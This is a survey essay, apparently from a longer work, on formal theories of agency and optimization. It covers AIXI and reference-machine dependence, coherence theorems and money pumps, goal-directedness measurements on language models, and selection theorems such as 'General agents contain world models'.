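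John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, found a related equivalence in 2021. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* defines optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. This is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, which is average utility weighted by probability. To see why, let u(x) be the utility of state x, let Z be the sum of 2ᵘ⁽ˣ⁾ over all states, and give each state the probability 2ᵘ⁽ˣ⁾/Z. An efficient code for these probabilities uses

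length of x = log₂ Z − u(x)

bits for state x. For four states, the numbers might be:

| State | Utility | Probability in the code | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| C | −2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| D | −2 | 1/8 | 3 |

Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by 1 bit, so raising the expected utility lowers the expected length by the same amount. With infinitely many states, the sum Z may be infinite, and then no such code exists. Where the equivalence holds, it is exact, but it does not determine which systems are optimizers. Every utility function corresponds to a code and vice versa, so one still has to choose among them.

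MEG and optimization power also coincide in a special case. Suppose a process has 1,024 options and always picks the eighth best, and utility is 1 for the best eight and 0 for the rest. The most random policy that always earns 1 gives each of the eight a probability of 1/8, which is 128 times its probability under random guessing. MEG is therefore log 128, or 7 bits, the same as the optimization power. If utility instead falls by the same amount with each step down the ranking, the optimization power is still 7 bits but MEG is only about 5.7. They differ because optimization power depends only on the order of the outcomes, while MEG also depends on how much better one is than another.

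Kenton and colleagues' theorems look most like the equivalence proofs of the 1930s. The researchers give one algorithm that turns a causal model with mechanism variables into a diagram of decisions and goals, and another that does the reverse. They prove that each algorithm undoes the other under certain assumptions, one of which is that agents choose the best policy after every change. However, the theorems relate two descriptions of the same system within a single theory, so they do not show that Kenton and colleagues' definition agrees with anyone else's.

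MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Discovering Agents*, describe a case where the theories differ. One can draw the causal model of the mouse with or without mechanism variables. Both versions describe the same situation, and MEG gives them the same score, but Kenton's algorithm finds an agent only in the version with mechanism variables. But MEG measures behavior only in the circumstances that actually occur, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that Kenton's experiments may be better at telling real goals from ones that merely fit the behavior seen so far.

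A different kind of theorem connects optimization with information. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* considers how far a policy can reduce the uncertainty, or entropy, about the state of its surroundings:

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A)

Here ΔH is the reduction that the policy achieves, and ΔH_blind is the largest reduction possible without a policy that responds to the surroundings. I(X; A) is the mutual information between the starting state X and the action A, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a dial is equally likely to be in any of four positions, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and an action turns it by a chosen number of notches. Turning it by a fixed amount leaves all four positions equally likely. An action that always brings the dial to the same position must depend on where the dial started, and so must carry 2 bits of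 information about that starting position.

The theorem helps explain why the ball seems different from the other systems. The ball reaches the bottom of the bowl without any action that depends on where it started. But the theorem requires only a correlation between state and action, which a lookup table can provide just as a chess program can, so it doesn't show that a successful optimizer must contain anything like a model of the world.

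*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several proposals, asks whether optimization, like information, could be measured in a single unit that works in every context. Results so far link some of the measures exactly, but each link depends on a choice of utility function, code or causal model that the theorems do not determine.

### Other definitions

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo define when a machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent cannot directly observe the state of the world. It must be possible to consistently interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs about that hidden state, and its outputs as good choices given those beliefs. Unlike Kenton's definition, theirs does not depend on how the machine came to exist.

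A definition based on internal states can distinguish machines that behave alike. But a consistent interpretation of those states does not have to match the machine's actual surroundings, so even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as modeling its own influence on the world. MEG would give that machine a score of zero because it cannot affect anything.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defines an agent as something that sustains itself by balancing curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity concerns errors in predicting the world, and empowerment is the amount of information a system's actions can carry into its future observations. Kapelko admits that the definition has rather weak formal grounds. The central formula also has a sign problem, because agents are supposed to increase their empowerment, but the formula adds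 it to a quantity they minimize. Minimizing that quantity would reduce empowerment unless empowerment's coefficient is negative. The proposal shows that people are still suggesting new definitions, but it is not yet a serious rival to the other five.

### Measurements on language models

Researchers have recently begun to measure goal-directedness in language models. This is difficult because a model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to distinguish these cases by measuring how far a model uses its capabilities to pursue the goal it has been given.

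The method compares a model's performance on a larger task with what its separate abilities should allow. Suppose guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and a model using all its measured abilities should succeed 80% of the time. If the model succeeds 50% of the time, it has achieved half the expected improvement over guessing. If a weaker model should succeed only 50% of the time and does, it has used its abilities fully. The two models perform equally well, but the weaker one is more goal-directed by this measure.

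The study applied its definition to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and found that most of them were not fully goal-directed. The definition takes the goal from the instructions, so it does not test whether a model has goals of its own. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may not be using its abilities, or it may lack a skill for combining them that the separate tests don't measure. The results cover models from early 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

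*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behavior with evidence from inside the model. The researchers first gave a language model agent standard tests of ability. They then changed its environment in controlled ways and gave it tasks with several goals, some of which were only steps toward another.

The agent's behavior depended on the task's difficulty, but changes that left the difficulty the same had little effect. The agent handled instrumental goals well. It also responded to irrelevant cues that resembled goals, so the assigned goal did not fully explain its behavior. Under a purely behavioral definition, these results are mixed evidence that the agent was pursuing the assigned goal.

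The researchers also used probes, which are small programs trained to read particular information from a network's internal activity. They tested whether information relevant to the goal was present before and after the model reasoned about its next move. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that such evidence might reveal a system's goals more reliably than behavior alone. It could in principle distinguish the chess program from the lookup table, but a probe shows only that the information is present. Showing that the information guides the model's actions requires further experiments, such as changing the internal activity and observing what the model does.

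## Universal intelligence and the choice of reference machine

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent, called AIXI, directly in terms of computability. AIXI does best on average over all the environments that a machine can simulate. These environments are the same under all the definitions of computability, since the definitions agree, but the average depends on the choice of universal machine. An average over infinitely many environments needs weights, and Hutter based them on the lengths of programs. Two universal machines can compute the same functions with programs of very different lengths.

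### Kolmogorov complexity and invariance

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, the length of the shortest program that prints it, depends on the universal machine that runs the program. Let K_U(x) be the complexity of the string x, in bits, on the machine U. A different machine V may need a longer or shorter program. But suppose q is a program that makes U imitate V. If U receives q followed by any program p for V, it prints whatever V would print. Therefore

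K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length of q

The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each found this result, called the invariance theorem, independently in the 1960s.

For two programming languages, the constant is roughly the length of an interpreter for one written in the other. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, a string whose complexity is 10 million bits in one language has a complexity of at most 10.1 million in the other. For a string of 100 bits, a bound this loose is almost uninformative. Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, so a text as long as *War and Peace* would have practically the same complexity on all of them.

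The theorem requires more than Turing's kind of universality, because imitating a machine must add only a fixed number of bits to that machine's programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a universal machine that fails this condition. Its programs consist of a row of 1s, a 0 and another row of 1s. The length of the first row is the number of the machine to imitate, and the length of the second encodes that machine's input. This machine can imitate any other, but an input of 20 bits becomes a row of more than a million 1s.

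Even when the invariance theorem holds, its constant can be enormous. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example that compares an ordinary universal machine with a rigged one, using a string s produced by a million coin tosses. The rigged machine prints s if its program is 0. If its program begins with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The complexity of s is about a million bits on the ordinary machine and 1 bit on the rigged one, while no other string's complexity rises by more than 1 bit.

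In some uses the constant is harmless. Solomonoff proposed predicting the next digit of a sequence by considering every program that fits the digits so far and giving shorter programs more weight. On any computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore raises this limit by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence is.

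### A measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the idea behind AIXI into a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. An agent, or policy, is any rule that gives a probability to each action after each possible history. An environment is a computable rule that does the same for observations and rewards. Rewards are never negative and never add up to more than 1, so the expected total V(π, μ) of policy π in environment μ lies between 0 and 1. The universal intelligence of π is

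Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. No program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

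The measure gives some sensible results. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher.

AIXI has the highest score of any agent. It starts with the weights 2^(−K(μ)), called its prior, and adjusts them according to how well each environment fits the history so far. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No machine can carry this out, because K is not computable. Researchers still use the measure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as a formal definition of machine intelligence and explains that AIXI is optimal on average under this prior, although other agents may do better in particular environments.

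Legg and Hutter called the measure unbiased, partly because all the proposed models of computation had turned out to be equivalent. They conceded that changing the reference machine (the universal machine used to define K) can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

### How a constant can reverse a ranking

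Suppose that only two environments matter. Policy A earns 1 in environment X and 0 in Y, and policy B earns 0 in X and 1 in Y. Two machines assign the complexities as follows:

| Reference machine | K(X) | K(Y) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Second | 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

The invariance theorem holds here with a constant of 9 bits. That is negligible compared with the complexity of a text as long as *War and Peace*, but this formula uses complexity as an exponent. The theorem therefore guarantees only that no score changes by a factor of more than 2⁹, or 512, and a change that large is enough to reverse the ranking. Adding more environments does not reduce the problem, because most of the weight belongs to environments with short programs, and for those the constant is large compared with the complexity. The same problem affects the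 comparison of agents with devices if one weights the explanations by program length.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. They constructed universal machines on which AIXI behaves absurdly.

One construction assumes that each action is 0 or 1 and that the agent cares only about its first m steps. The new machine reads the first m bits of every program as a mask, and wherever the mask has a 1, it reverses the agent's action before passing it on. For every program that rewards the action 0 at some step, there is an equally long program that rewards 1 instead. The two cancel out, so AIXI expects the same reward whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since all its programs are longer than m bits.

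The other construction can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however bad. It adds an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. This environment gets 100 times as much weight as the usual mixture. AIXI therefore assigns probability 100/101 to receiving no reward after a departure, so it values departing at no more than 1/101. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.01 from following the policy, it keeps following it. It never learns that the punishment isn't real, because the added environment and the usual mixture behave identically until it departs. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, so does AIXI, which is worse than guessing at random.

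Leike and Hutter found that AIXI's intelligence score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure stays fixed but AIXI is built on another reference machine. They also found that if AIXI stays fixed but the measure's machine changes, AIXI can score almost 0 while other policies score almost 1, and that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

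They also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property, which had seemed to support AIXI on every machine, does not favor it over any other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this condition because, wherever another policy first departs from it, some computable environment gives reward forever after the original policy's action and none after the other's.

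These theorems show that bad machines exist, but they don't show that any ordinary machine is bad. Requiring that a machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs would not exclude the machine behind the threat in the example above. That machine needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one. The length of the program for the other direction depends mainly on the length of the chosen policy's description, and "do nothing" has a short description. Somebody would also have to choose the standard machine. Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but he and Leike later concluded that it is a relative theory of intelligence.

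### The search for a natural machine

Müller had already tried to find a machine-independent weighting, using the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. The rigged machine described earlier needs only 1 bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. Müller considered feeding random bits to a universal machine. Each bit can make it behave like a different machine, so the bits produce a random walk among machines. The long-run frequencies with which the walk visited each machine would be natural weights, but Müller showed that no such frequencies exist. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines, each very likely to turn into the next, and compared it to a computer virus. He also argued that any method of removing the dependence on the choice of machine must fail, because one can always rename the strings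 that the machines print.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing an encoding for the machines it imitates, and that it may be easier to argue for a natural encoding. The conditions on codings that were enough for computability don't help here, because they don't limit the length of the codes, and the intelligence score depends on that length.

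Averaging over all universal machines does not settle the choice either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved that every weighted average of universal machines' priors is itself the prior of some universal machine, provided that a machine can approximate the weights from below. Conversely, every universal machine's prior is such an average. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights and leaves the range of possible priors the same.

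Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, proposed a condition that excludes some bad machines. They allow negative rewards, so that each environment has a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped, and they require an environment and its mirror image to be equally complex. One can modify a universal machine to meet this condition by making the first bit of each program determine whether to reverse the rewards. An agent that ignores rewards, such as one that does nothing, gains as much in each environment as it loses in the mirror image, so it scores exactly 0 and can no longer come close to the maximum.

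However, this condition does not determine how complex each pair of mirror-image environments is. If A does well in X and its mirror image, and B does well in Y and its mirror image, a machine that swaps the complexities of the two pairs still reverses the ranking of A and B. Alexander and Hutter suggest that the dependence on the machine "could be considered a feature", since there may be many kinds of intelligence. For example, if the machine made chess environments the easiest to program, the score would measure skill at chess. This use of the formula is reasonable, but it gives up the idea of a single ideal agent.

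Turing arrived at his machine by analyzing what a clerk does. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) notes that the idea of general intelligence also comes from observing people, but much more loosely. The ordinary idea of intelligence doesn't determine which environments should count as simple, so an analysis like Turing's has little basis for choosing a reference machine.

### Changing the agent or the standard

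Another response is to make the agent explore more, so that its experience eventually outweighs its prior. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike proved in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that the gap between this agent's expected future reward and the highest achievable shrinks to zero on average in every environment the agent considers. The result holds for any prior that gives each of those environments some weight. AIXI lacks this property because it may settle for its present strategy and stop exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends adding exploration to remedy bad priors.

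The guarantee is weak because an agent can meet it even after an irreversible mistake. Suppose that in one environment, one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and that a second environment swaps the two. No agent can know in advance which environment it is in. After the wrong choice, every action earns 0, so the agent counts as optimal from then on. To meet the standard in every environment, an agent must also explore every trap, since any of them might conceal a reward. The standard doesn't depend on the reference machine, but it also doesn't depend on what happens in any finite period.

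In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers avoid weights. They define an agent's loss in an environment as the gap between its score and the best score any agent achieves there, and look for the agent whose largest loss is smallest. Policies A and B are then equally bad, since each has a loss of 1 in one environment, and a policy that earns 0.6 in both would beat them. This ranking depends on which environments one includes, but not on a reference machine. If one includes both versions of the choice between 1 forever and 0 forever, every agent with a fixed first action has the largest possible loss, so the standard ranks all such agents equally.

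### Agency and frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of dependence affects agency in general. They adopt a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that one can't check any of these conditions without first making a choice:

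- Someone holding a stick might end at the hand or at the tip of the stick. In a program that uses a neural network, one can count the early layers as part of the agent or of its environment, and the optimal policy can depend on which one chooses.
- A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall. The method in *Discovering Agents* for making such distinctions depends on the variables in the causal model.
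- A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°. A goal that values all outcomes equally fits any behavior at all. One needs some principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

A frame of reference is a set of these four choices. Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that it too is relative to a frame.

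That conclusion does not follow automatically. Each condition could depend on the frame even if the combination did not. For example, there might be no frame in which a rock satisfies all four conditions at once. To show that agency itself depends on the frame, we need a system that counts as an agent in one frame but not in another. The mouse looking for cheese is such a system, at least under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because their algorithm finds an agent only if the causal model includes mechanism variables.

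The claim that the choices are arbitrary is harder to defend, because several choices may be possible without being equally good. Abel and colleagues mention that one could follow Dennett and select frames by how well they predict behavior, but they leave open which principles of selection are defensible. If one frame always predicted best, people who used it would agree about which systems are agents. Abel and colleagues also say they have neither an exact definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim.

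*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) takes the opposite view, that an agent must determine its own goals or norms. It objects that if an outside agent must draw the system's boundary, something else must draw that agent's boundary, and so on forever. This objection succeeds only if drawing a boundary requires an agent, but a boundary can simply be an input to a definition, just as a coordinate system can be defined without an observer at its origin.

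Definitions of a relative concept can still converge. If a train is going 100 km/h, a passenger walking forward at 5 km/h relative to the train moves at 105 km/h relative to the ground. Speed lacks the independence that Gödel admired in computability, but physicists agree on how to define it and how to convert it between frames. Computability also has a relative version. If a machine can look up the digits of an infinite sequence, the functions it can compute depend on the sequence. Logicians have extended the definitions of the 1930s to cover such lookups, and the extended definitions agree for every sequence.

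Definitions of agency could converge in the same way if they counted the same systems as agents whenever the frame was the same. But Abel and colleagues' frame includes the principle that separates meaningful goals from empty ones and the changes that count as adaptation, which are the points on which existing definitions differ. Any disagreement between definitions can therefore be described as a difference of frame, and agreement within a frame becomes trivial.

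A narrower frame would fix only the boundary, the variables, the available actions and the proposed goal. Stating these would settle some of the disputed cases. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat is an agent only if the boundary includes its designers, and the bottle cap's MEG score depends on whether letting the water out is one of its available actions. The ball in the bowl would remain in dispute. Even if everyone treats its direction as a decision and the bottom of the bowl as its goal, it gets the maximum MEG score but is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

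## Coherence theorems as a possible convergence on rational agency

Some researchers think that separate lines of work have already converged on expected utility maximization as the formal account of rational agents, much as they converged on one definition of computability. An expected utility maximizer picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Yudkowsky argues for this account in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He cites a large family of coherence theorems, which he takes to show that an agent who breaks certain consistency rules does worse by its own standards. He calls the theorems "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and says that no rival to expected utility has comparable support.

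### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader makes three offers:

| Offer | The agent now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A | C | $1 |
| B in exchange for C | B | $2 |
| A in exchange for B | A | $3 |

The agent wanted every swap, but it ends up with what it started with and is 3 dollars poorer. Its strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy (refusing all the offers) is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. No utilities fit its preferences either, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

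Yudkowsky describes a similar pump for the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring the certain million requires

u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million)

Preferring the 45% chance requires 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million), and doubling both sides gives the opposite inequality.

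Yudkowsky exploits someone with both preferences by setting a switch to the certain million and announcing that a coin toss will decide whether the person plays at all. Before the toss, the person has a 50% chance of $1 million and pays a cent to move the switch to the other gamble, for a 45% chance of $5 million. If the coin allows the person to play, they now prefer the certain million and pay another cent to switch back.

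This pump works only on someone who doesn't plan ahead, because a person who foresaw moving the switch back would not pay the first cent. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that his demonstrations are only intuitive arguments that coherence theorems ought to exist, not the theorems themselves, so the case for convergence depends on the published theorems.

### What the theorems assume and conclude

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities. They used four axioms:

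- **Completeness:** For any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the alternative is Z in both cases. The Allais preferences violate this axiom.
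- **Continuity:** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there are utilities such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find them, one can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between Y and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, Y has a utility of 0.7. Losses and exploitation do not appear in the theorem.

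Leonard Savage extended this result in 1954 to cases where the probabilities are not given. His agent chooses among acts whose outcomes depend on unknown facts, such as whether it will rain. If its preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, which again include completeness and transitivity, one can derive both probabilities and utilities from those preferences. For example, an agent that would rather bet on rain than on a fair coin landing heads, for the same prize, treats rain as more than 50% likely. Neither theorem is stated in terms of losses.

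Bruno de Finetti's theorem of the 1930s, known as the Dutch book argument, does concern losses. Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if some event happens, at prices that reflect how likely he thinks the event is. If his prices for a coin toss are 60 cents for heads and 70 cents for tails, a customer can sell him both tickets for $1.30. Only one ticket will pay $1, so the bookmaker loses 30 cents however the coin lands. De Finetti proved that a guaranteed loss is impossible exactly when the prices satisfy the laws of probability. His theorem constrains the bookmaker's beliefs but not what he wants.

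Richard Cox derived the laws of probability in 1946 without relying on bets. He assumed that real numbers can represent degrees of belief and that certain rules connect them. For example, belief in "p and q" should depend only on belief in p and on belief in q given p. He concluded that one can rescale such degrees of belief so that they obey the laws of probability. His theorem also does not cover preferences.

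Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, also from the 1940s, connects losses with choices. It concerns policies for acting on observations. If there are finitely many states of the world, observations and actions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every state at least some chance. The following example has two states and no observations:

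| Option | Payoff if it rains | Payoff if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Choosing between A and B by tossing a coin gives an average of 2 in either state, so C is dominated. No probability of rain makes C the best option either. If the probability of rain is p, the expected payoffs of A and B are 4p and 4(1 − p), and one of these is always at least 2. The payoffs in the table are already utilities, however. Wald's theorem derives the probabilities, but it assumes an agent whose preferences among outcomes are complete and transitive.

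### Do the theorems describe the same class of agents?

The 1930s definitions of computability all classified functions on whole numbers, but the coherence theorems do not share a subject. De Finetti and Cox described consistent beliefs, while von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Wald described consistent choices.

The agreement about beliefs is fairly impressive, since de Finetti began with betting losses and Cox with rules of reasoning, and both arrived at the laws of probability. The agreement about choice is weaker evidence, because all three theorems assume complete and transitive preferences, and Savage's proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's result to obtain the utilities. Kreisel worried that equivalent definitions of computability might share a systematic error, and here the shared assumptions about preferences could be such an error.

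Completeness is the obvious axiom to question, because there is a well-behaved theory without it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that if completeness is dropped and versions of the other axioms are kept, the agent has a set of utility functions instead of one. It prefers X to Y only if X's expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set and higher under at least one. These agents form a larger class than expected utility maximizers. To justify excluding the additional ones, a coherence argument would have to show that incomplete preferences lead to losses.

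### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that every agent who fails to maximize expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. His post, *There are no coherence theorems*, goes through the results that Yudkowsky and others had cited, and none of them shows this.

Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make them prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If they still have no preference, they have a preferential gap. They can pick one when forced to, but this doesn't show that they are indifferent.

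The philosophers Ruth Chang and Johan Gustafsson have discussed a money pump that exploits such gaps. An agent with the egg and a dollar swaps both for the album, which it does not consider worse. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, which it does not consider worse than the album, and so has lost a dollar. Unlike the agent with circular preferences, which wanted every swap it made, this agent did not prefer either swap.

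An agent with gaps can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. Thornley proves that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Gustafsson has published money pumps for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Thornley's reply to the pump for completeness therefore weakens the other three too.

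Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered with a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for changing any possible world into any other, and never pays a positive total for a series of changes that ends in the world where it started. Then if it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it would have to be paid to go from world 3 back to world 1, because otherwise the three changes would form a money pump.

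Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out circular preferences, which is much weaker than requiring expected utility maximization. Shah agreed that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every change. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics but not on whether earlier writers had made a mistake. Thornley thought they had, while Shah thought they had only left an assumption unstated, as people often do when they describe theorems in ordinary language.

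Part of the dispute is about what counts as a coherence theorem. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* also includes results that match consistent beliefs or decisions with a mathematical structure, whether or not they mention losses. There are plenty of coherence theorems by that standard. But the argument for convergence needs theorems showing that incoherence can lead to losses, and Thornley is right that the cited theorems don't show this.

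The protective rule makes an agent's choices depend on its past. An agent that started with the album might trade it for the egg, while an agent that gave up the egg and a dollar to get the album must refuse that trade. The two agents have the same preferences and possessions but choose differently. Although this dependence on the past looks odd, neither agent loses anything by it.

### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

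Shah had raised a different objection in 2018. A robot that only twitches maximizes utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a 2021 AI Impacts post by Katja Grace, explains that because every sequence of behavior is compatible with maximizing expected utility, we cannot predict anything about how a system will behave just from knowing that it is an expected utility maximizer. It need not pursue goals in any ordinary sense. MEG, a measure of goal-directedness, has the same problem when the target is the system's own actions.

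The objection loses its force if someone decides beforehand what counts as an outcome. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If only her final fruit matters, and she prefers more of each kind, her trades cannot maximize any utility function, because she would have had 3 more apples if she hadn't traded. If the trades themselves can matter to her, some utility function fits what she did.

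The choice of what counts as an outcome also matters for Thornley's agent. If the outcomes are the egg, the album and the dollar, no single utility function represents an agent with gaps in its preferences, yet nobody can exploit it. If the outcomes are whole histories, accepting the egg after giving up a dollar is a different outcome from accepting it without giving up a dollar, and some utility function fits the agent's choices. Requiring agents to maximize expected utility therefore either excludes some agents that lose nothing or, if outcomes are defined broadly enough, excludes no behavior.

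Grace argues that coherence still pushes agents toward goal-directed behavior, because an agent that already wants ordinary things has a reason to remove inconsistencies that keep it from getting them. This is plausible, but it assumes the agent already has preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices could thwart. Shah likewise thinks that the plausible reasons to expect goal-directed AI don't come from coherence theorems. The theorems don't determine which systems have preferences, so they can't be used to decide whether a thermostat or a ball in a bowl is an agent.

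### Inferring inner structure from performance

A different kind of theorem, which Wentworth named a selection theorem in 2021, starts with how well an agent performs and derives something about what is inside it. An early example is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, published in 1970. They proved that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator's action is a fixed function of the system's state. They counted this function as a model, so a regulator that always does the same thing would qualify. This result is much weaker than the summary people often give, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

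Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a more informative result. They considered an agent that makes one decision and knows which changes someone has made to its environment. Like Kenton and colleagues, they regarded adapting to such changes as characteristic of agents. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The agent makes the best decision after every change in a large class. The class includes setting any variable in the environment to any value, and choosing among such changes at random.
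- The decision affects the agent's utility directly, not by changing the environment.
- The best decision depends on how the environment works.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, the agent's decisions determine a complete causal model of the variables that influence its utility.

For example, suppose an agent guesses whether a pavement is wet and earns 1 point if it is right. It knows that with probability w someone has turned on a sprinkler, and that otherwise someone has dried the pavement. If the sprinkler wets the pavement 80% of the time, the chance that the pavement is wet is 0.8w. "Wet" is the better guess only if this chance is above 0.5, or w is above 0.625. An observer who sees the agent change its guess at w = 0.625 can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 80%. Repeating the test with the sprinkler turned off shows whether the sprinkler makes a difference.

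If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the model is approximate and may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after all such changes. The decisions and the model therefore contain the same information. This result resembles the two-way translations of the 1930s, but it relates an ability to a body of knowledge, not one definition of agency to another. The ability is also very hard to achieve, since the agent must decide well even after changes to variables it can't observe.

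Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to decisions that affect the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of such decisions.

### World models from success at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced the changes to the environment with a variety of goals. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem applies under these conditions:

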